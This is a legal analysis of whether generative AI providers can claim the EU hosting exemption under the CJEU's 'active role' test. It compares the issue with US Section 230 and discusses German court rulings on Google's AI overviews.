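# The EU hosting exemption, the "active role" test and generative AI providers

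## The hosting exemption and the "active role" test

The hosting exemption is a rule of European Union law that protects companies that store other people's material online, such as web hosts, video platforms and marketplaces. A company is not liable for illegal material a user uploads, as long as it did not know about the material and removed it promptly once it did. The rule, often called the safe harbour, dates from the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 and is now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation.

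The hosting exemption was written in 2000, without generative AI in mind. If someone falsely writes on a discussion forum that a named dentist has a conviction for fraud, the dentist can sue the writer, but the forum's operator is exempt from liability unless it learns of the post and leaves it up. If a chatbot produces the same sentence when a patient asks about the dentist, the company behind it might claim the same exemption, arguing that it only ran the service and would have removed the sentence on request. Whether that argument succeeds depends partly on whether a chatbot's output counts as something a user provided, which is doubtful. It also depends on the "active role" test, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has developed in cases about handbags, perfume, pirated music and gambling. Under this test, a company loses the exemption if it plays an active role that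 gives it knowledge of, or control over, the stored material.

### What the exemption covers

Article 14 of the E-Commerce Directive, reprinted within a judgment on YouTube in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026), applies to services that consist of storing information "provided by a recipient of the service", meaning any person or business that uses it. The provider is not liable for what it stores at a user's request if it has no actual knowledge of the illegality or if, once it knows, it acts "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access. For damages claims, the provider must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. The exemption does not apply if the user acts under the provider's authority or control, as an employee posting on the company's site might.

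The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) moved this rule almost word for word into Article 6, which replaced the old Article 14 in February 2024. Judgments on Article 14 are therefore still the main guide to Article 6. The Act also added that a marketplace where consumers buy from traders cannot use the exemption against consumer protection claims if it presents an item in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the platform itself is the source.

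Under Article 8 DSA (formerly Article 15 of the directive), member states may not impose a general duty on providers to monitor what they store or to go looking for signs of illegality. Without that bar a national parliament could empty the exemption by ordering hosts to read everything. Article 7 is new, and meets a worry that hosts had voiced for years: a company that checks uploads voluntarily might acquire the very knowledge that costs it the exemption. A provider now keeps its protection if the only thing against it is that it searched for illegal content diligently and in good faith. (If the search turns something up, the provider knows about that item and has to act on it.)

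Even when the exemption protects a host from damages, a court or public authority can order it to end or prevent an infringement. The exemption also does not remove data protection duties, as the CJEU held in *Russmedia* on 2 December 2025. An unknown user of a Romanian classifieds site had posted an advertisement falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services. The operator removed it when she complained, but by then it had spread to other sites. According to the German law firm Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026), the Court classed the operator and the advertiser as joint controllers, which means that they share legal responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement. Some of the duties that follow from this apply before publication. The dentist might therefore have a data protection claim whether or not the hosting exemption applies.

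Losing the exemption does not in itself make a provider liable. The CJEU explained in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011, paragraph 107) that the grounds of liability come from the applicable national law, and that the E-Commerce Directive only rules liability out in certain situations. A chatbot company without the exemption is in roughly the same position as a newspaper. A dentist suing it for defamation would still have to establish the claim under, say, Irish or German law, and might fail.

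### Neutrality: Google's keywords and eBay's listings

Article 14 does not mention an active role. The Court took the idea from recital 42 of the directive (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law). Recital 42 describes the protected activity as "of a mere technical, automatic and passive nature", with neither knowledge of nor control over the information. It is a slightly odd source because it is about running a communication network on which information is transmitted or temporarily stored. Advocate General Jääskinen, who advised the Court in the eBay case, objected that the recital was written for network operators, not hosts, but the Court used it anyway and has done so ever since.

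*Google France* (2010) was the first application. Google sold advertisers keywords, including other firms' trade marks such as Louis Vuitton's, and a search for a keyword brought up the advertiser's link. The Court held that Google could have the exemption if its role was neutral. Charging for the service, setting the payment terms and automatically matching keywords to searches did not make its role non-neutral. But the Court said at paragraph 118 that helping to draft the commercial message beside the link, or to choose the keywords, could do so. Someone who helps to write an advertisement knows what is in it and has shaped it. This remark is the closest the older case law comes to a service that composes text.

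*L'Oréal v eBay* followed a year later. eBay took a percentage of each sale, helped some sellers improve their listings, and bought Google advertisements for goods on its site. L'Oréal complained to eBay in 2007, was dissatisfied with the reply, and sued in several countries. Its English action concerned 17 items sold on eBay's British site. Two were counterfeits, and the rest were testers and samples not meant for sale or goods intended for North America.

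The Court distinguished eBay's Google advertisements from its sellers' listings. eBay was the advertiser in the Google advertisements, so trade mark law applied to it directly. In the listings, the sellers were using L'Oréal's marks, so eBay could potentially rely on the hosting exemption. According to paragraph 115, a marketplace can store offers, set the terms of its service, take payment and give customers general information and still be neutral. Under paragraph 116, it is no longer neutral between seller and buyer if it gives assistance such as optimising the presentation of particular offers or promoting them, and it cannot then rely on the exemption for the data relating to those offers.

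Those last words limit the damage. eBay would lose protection for the listings it had helped to polish and keep it for the others. (Which were which, the Court left to the English judges.)

At paragraph 120 the Court held that, in a damages case, even a neutral host loses the exemption if it failed to act after becoming aware of facts from which "a diligent economic operator" should have identified the illegality. The facts may come from the host's own investigation or from a complaint, though a vague or unsupported complaint may not suffice. This awareness differs from the knowledge that an active role brings. A neutral host that learns of an illegal listing can keep the exemption by removing the listing quickly, but quick removal does not help an active host, because the exemption never covered that listing.

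The legislature wrote the active role test into recital 18 of the DSA. The exemptions do not apply where the provider, "instead of confining itself to providing the services neutrally", "plays an active role" of the kind described in the eBay case. Recital 18 also goes further than the judgments had needed to, by excluding from the exemptions information "provided not by the recipient of the service but by the provider" itself, including information "developed under the editorial responsibility of that provider".

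### Why recommendations were not enough in 2021

In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court considered whether recommending videos, like promoting an offer, is an active role. A music producer had sued YouTube over recordings that users uploaded, and the publisher Elsevier had sued Cyando, whose service let people store and share files. The Court held that automatic indexing, a search function and recommendations based on users' profiles or preferences were not enough to find that a platform has specific knowledge of illegal content. It added at paragraph 109 that using software to detect infringing uploads does not make a platform active either.

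The outcome is reasonably consistent with the eBay case, because eBay had assisted particular sellers with particular offers, while YouTube applied the same software to everything. According to a later Opinion published by the Dutch legal database NDFR, Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe had gone further in his advice to the Court. He considered such algorithms merely technical processing, and said the operator controlled the conditions for displaying results but not the content itself.

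Recital 22 of the DSA repeats the Court's point almost verbatim. A provider is not considered to have "specific" knowledge solely because it "automatically indexes content uploaded to its service", offers search, or "recommends content on the basis of the profiles or preferences" of users. General awareness that some users store illegal content does not count as knowledge either.

All of this concerns knowledge, but the active role test has a second limb, control. The 2021 passage does not settle whether a recommendation algorithm amounts to control. Most people seem to have assumed that it did not, but the question came up again five years later over a French traffic app.

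### *WebGroup and Coyote System*

Coyote System sells a driving aid. A driver presses an icon to report an event, a police check for instance, and can attach a message or a photograph. The report goes to all other users at once, and they can dispute it. Software merges overlapping reports and deletes those that enough drivers have disputed. Coyote does not monitor what the reports contain. French law allows the authorities to forbid such services, for a limited time and in a limited area, from relaying reports of certain checks, and Coyote challenged the decree before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. One of its arguments was that the ban amounted to general monitoring. Only intermediaries can invoke the bar on general monitoring, so it mattered whether Coyote was a host. (The CJEU joined the case to one about age checks on pornographic websites, *WebGroup*, which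 explains the name and why most of the judgment has nothing to do with hosting.)

Coyote argued that its users "generate, classify, modify and remove reports from start to finish". In the Opinion published by NDFR, Advocate General Szpunar disagreed on a ground that comes before the question of active role. He reasoned that an algorithm pools drivers' reports to build a single picture of the traffic, and that drivers do not supply them to be stored and shown unchanged. He called the result a new "information layer" and argued that giving access to it was the main purpose of the service. In his view, hosting presupposes that the user starts the storage and circulation of the information and keeps some control over it. The exemption should therefore not cover a "conglomeration" in which the individual contributions are no longer identifiable.

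The Grand Chamber, the large formation of judges that sits in important cases, relied on control instead in its ruling of 16 June 2026. *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* (2026), by the London law firm Simkins, sets out the reasoning by paragraph. Knowledge and control are alternatives, so an operator that controls the stored information is outside the exemption "even if it does not become aware of that information" because a machine does the processing (paragraph 110). If the operator has used an algorithm to fix in advance the conditions on which information may or may not be distributed, it makes no difference that it never steps in to promote, alter or delete anything (paragraph 111). Under paragraph 112, an algorithm amounts to control if, in the interest of the operator or its service, it determines under what conditions, how and in what order of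 priority information is distributed or withheld. Categorising and indexing information to make it easier to find does not amount to control.

This is hard to reconcile with Saugmandsgaard Øe's 2021 argument that control over the conditions of display was harmless because it was not control over content. In the Grand Chamber's view, control over the conditions of broadcast can be control over the information.

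The Court left it to the French judges to apply the rule and classify Coyote, as García Vidal (2026) notes in *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State*. The classification may matter less to Coyote than to other providers. According to ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026), the Court held that France could impose the ban even if Coyote were a host, because the forbidden information was narrow enough for software to block without anyone reading the messages.

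The Court's press office was less careful when it wrote, in the subtitle of the CJEU's *Information society services* (2026), that providers "are liable for the content and information they control". The press release, which does not bind the Court, conflates losing the exemption with being liable. The Court had separated the two in the eBay case.

### *AGCOM v Google Ireland*

A month later, on 16 July 2026, a smaller chamber ruled on the exemption's knowledge condition. The case concerned a creator who promoted gambling sites in videos on five YouTube channels. Italy bans gambling advertising, and its communications regulator, AGCOM, fined Google €750,000 in 2022 and ordered it to take down 630 videos. A court in Lazio ruled that the hosting exemption protected Google, and AGCOM appealed.

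Unlike an ordinary uploader, this creator belonged to the YouTube Partner Programme, under which Google shares advertising revenue. Before admitting a channel, Google examined its main theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and metadata such as titles and descriptions. In the judgment, which kanzlei.biz reproduces, the Court said that a platform does not lose its protection by coming across an illegal video or hearing of one from a third party, since otherwise the rule about prompt removal would never apply. Citing *YouTube and Cyando*, it said that using detection software does not remove the protection either. But a platform can fall outside the exemption without knowing everything it stores. It is enough that its activity acquaints it with the "essential content" that a user has uploaded, as a review before a revenue-sharing deal does. Subject to the Italian court's checking the facts,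 Google "could not reasonably have been unaware" that the channels were about gambling.

The Court added that it makes no difference whether people or machines carry out the review. This is a little puzzling, because in the June ruling automation was the reason an operator might know nothing of what it stored. The Court did not reconcile the two rulings. Presumably the difference lies in the purpose of the processing. Google reviewed these channels individually, for originality and quality among other things, and used the results to decide whom to pay. This review was in addition to the checks it runs on every video.

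### How much of the exemption is left

Lawyers disagree about how far the June ruling reaches. Conventus Law's *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* describes the defence as "largely swept away" for platforms whose algorithms decide how and in what order people see content. The Court's second press release partly supports this view. A footnote in the CJEU's *Multimedia platforms* (2026) restates the algorithm rule as though YouTube's operator had already met its conditions, and omits the exception for indexing.

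The Belgian firm De Bandt reads the judgment more narrowly in *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*. On its reading, ranking or recommending does not in itself remove the exemption, which depends on whether the algorithm determines dissemination in the interest of the provider or its service. Simkins likewise concludes that the safe harbour survives, though platforms will find it harder to qualify for.

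The July judgment somewhat supports the narrow reading. The Court restated the algorithm rule but decided the case on Google's review of the channels and made no finding about YouTube's recommendations. If every recommendation system already put its operator outside the exemption, the Court would not have needed to discuss the partner programme in detail. This is weak evidence, since the Italian court had asked only about the programme. The citations of *YouTube and Cyando* are also weaker support than they appear, because the Court relied on paragraphs 105, 106 and 109, which cover neutrality and detection software, and not on the passage about recommendations.

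The DSA itself provides a better argument that a service can recommend content and still count as hosting. It defines an online platform as a kind of hosting service, then imposes transparency duties on online platforms that use recommender systems. If recommending content always meant that a service was no longer hosting, those duties would apply to nobody. The legislature cannot have intended that, and a court interpreting Article 6 will have to take this into account, which the Grand Chamber did not have to do when it interpreted the older directive.

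The wide reading probably goes too far. The narrow reading is still less favorable to platforms than it sounds, because it depends heavily on the phrase about the operator's interest, and it is hard to think of a commercial feed that isn't tuned in the interest of the service. A service whose search box sorts results by date would probably keep the exemption, while one that ranks a video feed to keep people watching risks losing it. Many services fall somewhere between the two.

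## Whether a model's output counts as information provided by a user

Because a chatbot produces new text rather than ranking what other people made, as a video feed does, someone defamed by that text has two separate arguments against giving the chatbot's provider the hosting exemption.

The authorship argument relies on the definition of hosting, which covers only information that a user provided and asked the service to store. According to this argument, a chatbot's user provides the prompt but the model produces the answer, so the exemption never covers the answer. A court that accepts this does not need to apply the active role test, which matters only for information that a user provided.

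The control argument applies even if the authorship argument is wrong and the answer counts as the user's information. The company trained the model, wrote the system instructions (standing directions that the model receives with every prompt) and installed filters that block some answers. That looks like control, which after the *Coyote System* ruling is enough to lose the exemption.

Either argument would be enough for a claimant. They have different weak points, though, and some services can answer one and not the other.

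### Who provides the answer

Most academics who have looked at the question accept the authorship argument. Philipp Hacker and colleagues wrote in 2023 that users request information through prompts but "can hardly be said to provide" it. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, quote that passage and agree that outputs fall outside the definition, although they want the DSA to apply to ChatGPT. Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo, in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), add the historical argument that intermediaries got special treatment because they had no editorial control, whereas a company whose system creates content looks more like a publisher.

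AI companies have tended to act as though they were platforms. Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Private ordering, generative AI and the 'platformisation paradigm'*, read the terms of 13 generative AI services in early 2023, including ChatGPT, Midjourney and DeepL. Almost all of them gave the user ownership of the output and left the user with the risk that it infringed copyright. OpenAI's terms also required users to cover any liability the company incurred through their use of ChatGPT. Several services accepted takedown notices, as if this would qualify them for a safe harbour. Edwards and colleagues do not think it does, because a host's service is storage, whereas people go to ChatGPT for access to the model.

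The contract terms do not help the provider against third parties. A bookseller defamed by ChatGPT's output never agreed to them, and a user can own the copyright in an answer without having provided it.

Vermeulen and Lemoine, two digital policy specialists, offered the reading most generous to AI companies in a London School of Economics blog post shortly before the DSA took full effect in February 2024. They mainly argued that a chatbot's operator stores prompts, which users plainly provide. But they added that an output "could also be considered as 'provided' by users", since users' queries prompt it. This treats causing an output as providing it. By the same reasoning, someone who writes to a newspaper's advice column provides the columnist's reply. Recital 18 also weighs against this reading, since it excludes information that comes from the service itself.

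The exemption's main condition fits generated text badly too. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes, safe harbours assume that liability depends largely on how a platform responds to notice, and a host responds by taking the item down. A chatbot's answer to one person is usually not on display anywhere, and deleting it does not stop the model from producing the same claim for the next person who asks. (The company can block a name altogether, which is a rough equivalent, but that removes the true statements along with the false one.)

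The authorship argument fails, however, when the user supplies the illegal words. If someone types a false accusation and tells the chatbot to repeat it exactly, the user has provided the information in any ordinary sense and the model has only copied it. This usually does little to help the company, because the only person who sees the answer already knew the accusation, and defamation generally requires that it reach somebody else.

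In most real requests, the user supplies only part of the output. If a user asks for an angry review that accuses a shop of fraud, the accusation comes from the user and the wording from the model, perhaps with a few details the model invented. If someone uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version, the user has supplied the face and the model supplies the body. In the eBay case the Court applied the exemption listing by listing, so a court could presumably separate the user's part of an output from the model's. It could still hold that the company lost protection for the user's part by helping to write it, as the Court suggested about advertisements in *Google France*. The dictation example is therefore a fairly good answer to the authorship argument but a much weaker one to the control argument.

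### Web pages and chat histories

Many chatbots search the web and restate what they find. Their operators could argue that the information comes from the people who wrote the pages, and that these people are the recipients of the service whose material the operators store.

*The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), an article about online advertising, notes that the term "recipient" is wide enough to include an advertiser. But an advertiser gives Google an advertisement and asks Google to show it, while the owner of a crawled website has asked for nothing. Recital 77 of the DSA says that owners of indexed websites do not actively engage with a search engine. It concerns how to count users, so it does not settle the point, but it makes the operators' case harder. Even Lorente and Gardhouse, who argue that search engines are hosting services, rely mainly on the queries that searchers type and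 the search engine keeps.

Failing to block a crawler is hardly a request for storage either. In *Like Company v Google*, a pending case about the reuse of news articles by Google's chatbot Gemini, Google argued that publishers implicitly license freely accessible articles for such reuse. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Advocate General Szpunar rejected the argument in an Opinion of 3 November 2026. The case concerns press publishers' rights, not hosting, but if making a page freely accessible does not imply permission to reuse its content, it can hardly imply a request to store that content.

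If a publisher did ask an AI company to store its pages, by submitting them under a contract, the company might be hosting those pages. A summary would still be a different text, and one that merges several pages would resemble the pooled traffic reports that Szpunar, in the earlier *Coyote System* Opinion, wanted to keep outside the exemption. The web page objection might work for a passage that the chatbot quotes from material a publisher deposited with the company, but it probably fails for ordinary summaries of the open web.

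AI companies have a much stronger case for the hosting exemption when it comes to prompts, uploaded files and chat histories. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that prompting a chatbot is an implicit request for storage, because the conversation depends on what the user said earlier and users can come back to it later. Edwards and colleagues disagree, arguing that storing prompts is not the service the company offers. Lorente and Gardhouse's argument is more convincing, at least for saved conversations. Someone who uploads a pirated novel to a chat and returns to it a week later is using storage, among other things, and the company should not be liable for the novel before it knows about it.

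But this protects the company only for what the user put in. A saved answer is a slightly harder case, because the user did ask the company to keep it. However, the definition also requires the user to have provided the answer, and saving it does not count as providing it.

### Whether control requires foresight

An AI company's best reply to the control argument is that it cannot predict its model's answers. No employee chose the sentence about the bookseller. The same prompt can produce different answers on different days, and another user might have received an accurate one. It therefore seems strange to say that the company controls the information.

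This reply probably fails after *Coyote System*, because the Court found control in the conditions an operator sets in advance. Coyote does not know which driver will report a police check, or where, but its software already determines what will happen to the report. Training and system instructions shape future answers in a similar way. Deciding how messages are worded should also amount to control if deciding their order can.

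This reasoning has a gap. Coyote's rules apply to a report that somebody has already written, and an engineer could work out the result by hand. By contrast, training a model only makes some answers more likely than others, so a company could argue that it never set any condition under which a claim about this bookseller would appear. The CJEU has not yet ruled on generative AI, so the question remains open. The argument would be more persuasive from a company that offered a raw model with no instructions. Commercial chatbots are trained at length to answer in a particular way and refuse particular requests, which seems to serve the service's own interest.

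Filters are the weakest evidence that an AI company controls its model's output. YouTube's detection software did not make it an active host, and Article 7 protects companies that look for illegal content in good faith. If an AI company lost the exemption by blocking defamatory answers, it would have a reason to block nothing. A claimant arguing for control would do better to rely on the model's training and instructions.

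Foresight may matter more in deciding whether the company is liable once it has no exemption. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's Spanish press release on *Like Company*, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar proposes that a chatbot's provider be responsible for infringing uses of press articles if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. The wording of the second condition echoes *YouTube and Cyando*, where the Court used it to decide when a platform itself infringes copyright through its users' uploads. So an AI company might get some of the leniency that platforms get, even if it is not a host. The Opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

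### One false claim in six settings

Suppose the false claim is that Jonas Pell, a bookseller, runs a subscription scam. An angry customer types it on a public page that an AI company lets its users create. The customer provided the claim and decided what it says, and the company merely stores it. The company can use the exemption until it learns of the claim, as any web host could. It does not matter that the company also sells access to a model. (If it ranked the pages in a feed, it would have the same worries as a video platform.)

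Somebody then asks the company's chatbot about Pell, and it quotes the customer's post word for word. The customer wrote those words and asked the company to store them, but didn't ask it to put them in this answer. The model selected them from everything it could have drawn on, which is closer to control than to indexing. The exemption arguably still applies, and this is more plausible if the answer names the post and links to it, as a search result would.

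If the claim comes from a blog and the chatbot summarises it accurately, the AI company has a weaker case for the exemption. The blogger provided the claim to the blog's host, which can rely on the exemption until it learns of the claim. The blogger provided nothing to the AI company, whose model selected the page and worded the summary. Accuracy may help the company under national defamation law, but it does not make the summary hosted information.

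The chatbot may also invent the claim, with no platform involved. The exemption is then implausible on both arguments, because nobody else provided the claim and the company has more control over how it came about than anyone else. In practice, the same answer can contain both summary and invention. Rijo describes a user in *Like Company* who asked Gemini to summarise an article about a Hungarian singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary included a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article.

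If the person who received the invented claim about Pell posts it on a social network, that person is the user who provided it to the network, even though a machine composed it. The network can be exempt on the usual conditions, with the usual doubt about whether its feed algorithm amounts to control. The hosting exemption doesn't apply to the AI company for the post, because the company doesn't store it. Whether the AI company must pay for the wider damage depends on national rules about causation. If one company runs both the network and the chatbot, it could be exempt for the post but not for the chatbot's answer.

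A custom chatbot is the hardest of these to classify. OpenAI lets paying users build their own version of ChatGPT, called a custom GPT, by adding instructions and files, and they can then offer it to other users. Lorente and Gardhouse consider this the clearest example of hosting in ChatGPT, and they are right about the instructions and files. If a rival bookseller uploads a document that accuses Pell, OpenAI hosts the document and can keep the exemption by deleting it promptly once it knows about the accusation. If the custom chatbot repeats the accusation to a customer, the rival provided the claim but OpenAI's model worded the answer. The two share control, and the exemption is plausible only for an answer that closely follows the document. If the document never mentions Pell and the model made the accusation up, OpenAI is in the same position as if ChatGPT itself had invented it, even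 though the rival built the chatbot.

### Section 230 in the United States

American law raises the same first question. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* quotes the statute's definition of such a provider, which is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Because of the words "in part", an AI company whose model helped to write something may itself be a content provider, and then it cannot say that the information came only from another.

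Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that the immunity should fail where the claimant can prove that the false information did not exist in any form before the chatbot published it. Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks it does not cover chatbot output. By contrast, Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue that generated content depends on user input and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. Their argument is close to Vermeulen and Lemoine's reading of "provided" and has the same weakness, because the fact that a tool works the same way for any purpose does not show that the user wrote the result.

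Courts have so far dealt mainly with AI tools on social networks. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes three rulings from the federal trial court for northern California. In *Ryan v. X* (2024), the court held that a platform could use generative AI to moderate posts and keep its Section 230 immunity. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), it found that using generative AI to improve advertisements might fall outside that immunity. Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports that the court later dismissed *Bouck*, in June, because federal securities law preempted the case. In *Suddeth*, decided in the same month as the first *Bouck* ruling, Meta kept its immunity because the plaintiffs had focused on algorithmic amplification.

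Munger, Tolles & Olson's July summary of an article by two of its lawyers, *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 immunity to generative AI, at least when a defendant seeks dismissal at the start of a case. Congress has not settled the matter. Fortune (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz's objection stalled Senator Josh Hawley's bill to deny AI companies immunity for what their systems generate.

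The two systems differ most in what happens after a complaint. Section 230 has no notice condition, and American courts have generally refused to read one into it since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). If a court held that the chatbot's claim about Pell was another person's information, the company would be immune from a defamation suit however often Pell complained. In the EU, a company that won the same point would have to act on the first well-supported complaint, and would still face the control argument. Meta kept its immunity in *Suddeth* despite its amplification, but after *Coyote System* an operator can lose the European exemption if its algorithm decides what people see.

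## What courts have decided about AI overviews and chatbots

National courts have begun ruling on who is responsible for generative AI's mistakes before the CJEU has decided the question. Most of these rulings are German, and several are provisional orders. The courts have usually held the company that offers the AI tool responsible, mostly without discussing the hosting exemption. Only a court in Munich seems to have expressly refused the exemption for generated text, and it addressed the point in one sentence.

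### Two publishers and an AI overview

An AI overview is a generated summary that a search engine shows above its list of links. In January 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "yes". It described the shop as known for dubious business practices, listed the features of the alleged scam and advised readers what to do. It also connected the publisher and its subsidiary to unrelated companies. Its first source was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither the publisher nor the subsidiary.

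The publishers' lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. Newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

On 28 May 2026, one of Munich's regional courts, Landgericht (LG) München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order is a preliminary injunction, so the publishers needed only credible evidence, not full proof. It is not final, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). Google announced an appeal on 12 June and described the errors as "specific and narrow", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge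 German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). No appeal ruling seems to have appeared by early December.

### Direct and indirect responsibility

Under German law, a person whose rights are infringed can demand that the infringement stop, even if nobody was at fault. A person is directly responsible if their own conduct caused the infringement, and indirectly responsible if they willingly contributed to somebody else's. Search engines have traditionally been only indirectly responsible for the pages they list. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that this means they are liable only after somebody notifies them of a manifest infringement.

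A search engine becomes directly responsible for other people's content if it adopts that content as its own. The test is whether a reasonable average user would conclude that the operator had taken responsibility for the content. Courts are supposed to be cautious about finding that it has.

The German categories resemble the hosting exemption because an indirectly responsible company and an exempt host must both act once they receive a good enough complaint. But a German court can, as the Munich court did, find a company directly responsible without asking who provided the information or whether the company played an active role.

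The court held that the overview was Google's own statement. The overview presented the search results in its own words and under its own headings, with a "yes" at the start and advice at the end. Above all, it made claims that none of the linked pages made. Google was responsible for the AI's output because it had introduced the AI and only it could influence the algorithms.

The court relied mainly on the invented connections, but they were not essential. Some of the claims may have come from customer reviews, such as the claim that the shop did not unlock digital content customers had paid for. The court held at paragraph 81 that Google had adopted these too, because the overview's wording was not in the reviews. On this reasoning, an overview that fairly rephrases a real complaint could also be Google's own statement.

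### Why Google's earlier victories did not help

Google relied on two rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In one, from 2018, the court held that a search engine operator does not have to check pages before listing them. It reasoned that people could hardly use the internet without search engines, and that an operator with no contact with a page's author cannot easily find out whether the page is lawful. The operator therefore has to act only when a specific complaint reveals a violation that is obvious at first glance.

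The Munich court found that neither reason applied to AI overviews. Google can compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anyone. People can navigate the internet with ordinary links, so the overview is merely convenient. This second point may become weaker if people get used to reading the overview and ignoring the links. Google also argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but offered no evidence.

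The 2013 autocomplete ruling was more awkward for the court because it was a precedent for treating generated text as Google's own while still requiring notice. The Federal Court of Justice had held that Google was in principle responsible for its search suggestions because its own program produced them from users' queries. It described this activity as more than purely technical, automatic and passive, which is close to the language of recital 42 of the E-Commerce Directive. But it held that Google generally had to act only once it knew of a possible violation.

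The Munich court replied that autocomplete suggests a question, whereas an overview formulates an answer. This difference makes a false overview more harmful than a false suggestion, but it does not obviously explain why notice should matter for suggestions and not for overviews. The court later left open the possibility of a notice rule for overviews.

Google also argued that the links show users where the information comes from, and that users know they should not trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the audience could have checked it. The same rule already applies to newspaper headlines under German press law, because many people read only the front page. The overview made sense by itself and contained no warning that it might be unreliable. If users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed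 for it.

### Complaints, victims and Article 6

At paragraph 45, the court considered whether Google's duty to review an overview might arise only after a complaint. It did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form, and Google had not checked the text against its sources. But it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations.

In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker says it thinks this passage could matter more to search engines than the finding that the overview was Google's own, and expects it to raise the standard for handling complaints. If higher courts adopt the idea, an AI company without the exemption could still be safe from injunctions until somebody complains. That would be fairly close to a host's protection, but the company would have to investigate complaints more thoroughly than search engines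 do now.

The court argued at paragraph 46 that someone defamed on a discussion forum can sue the person who wrote the post, but the two publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, because those owners had never made the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the victim of a less obvious one would have nobody to sue.

This argument is strong where the AI has invented something, but weaker where an overview repeats what a page says, since the victim can then sue the page's author. The court also made it about the German rule on obvious violations, not about the hosting exemption, which has no such limit. Even so, under the exemption nobody would have to compensate the victim of an invented claim for harm done before the complaint.

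At paragraph 47, the court held that Google could not rely on the Article 6 exemption because it was not acting only as a hosting provider. The court inferred this from its finding that Google was directly responsible under German law, without mentioning the eBay case or the active role test. This reasoning is a little backwards, since Article 6 has its own conditions, which national law cannot change. The result is probably still right, because the authorship argument supports the same conclusion, at least for the invented claims.

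The court also did not strictly need to rule on Article 6, because the publishers wanted an order to stop, not damages, and the court had noted at paragraph 28 that Article 6 leaves such orders possible. A claim for damages would better test the exemption.

Google's own content could still have been lawful, and Google won on two points. The publishers objected to a claim that they worked with a debt collector. The court did not consider this claim damaging enough to require Google to prove it was true, and the publishers had not shown it was false. They also objected to an accusation that appeared in neither overview.

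The main accusation, of dubious business practices, counted as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is harsh or unreasonable. Google still lost on this point because the opinion rested on the false connection to other companies. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody at Google held it. This reasoning is unfavorable to AI companies because it treated the overview as Google's own statement but gave it less protection as an opinion.

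### Imitation perfumes in Berlin

Four days later, a regional court in Berlin took a much more favorable view of Google's AI answers. The claimant in LG Berlin II (2026) belongs to a perfume and cosmetics group. When users asked Google for "scent twins" (cheap imitations) of one of the company's perfumes, the AI overview listed sellers and linked to their websites. So did AI Mode, a version of Google Search that lets users ask follow-up questions. Advertisements for the originals and the imitations appeared above some of the overviews. The company sought a preliminary injunction for trade mark infringement and unfair competition.

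Under EU trade mark law, Google could infringe only if it used the marks itself, which required it to control the use and make the marks part of its own commercial communication. The court held that Google did neither. In its view, a reasonably attentive user sees the AI answers as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. The many links support this impression, but the court thought users would have it even if the AI did not expressly refer to its sources.

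The court also held that Google does not steer what the answers contain. It reasoned that their content depends on which information published by others fits the query, according to patterns the AI has recognised. Nothing suggested that Google favoured its advertisers. The unfair competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume seller do not compete, and because any boost to the imitators' sales was a side effect.

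### How far Munich and Berlin disagree

The law firm SKW Schwarz argues in *KI Flash* (2026) that the two judgments do not necessarily contradict each other. It reads both courts as asking whether an output still looks like search results or has become an independent statement by the provider. This reading fits the outcomes, because the perfume answers summarised comparisons that sellers had published, while the Munich overview made accusations that none of its sources contained.

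The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile, because both made general statements about the same Google feature. The Munich court treated the overview as Google's own answer, despite the links, and thought that only Google could influence the algorithms. The Berlin court treated it as a summary of other people's pages, which the links helped to show, and thought that Google had no decisive influence on the result. The two courts would probably disagree about an overview that accurately paraphrases a false accusation from one website.

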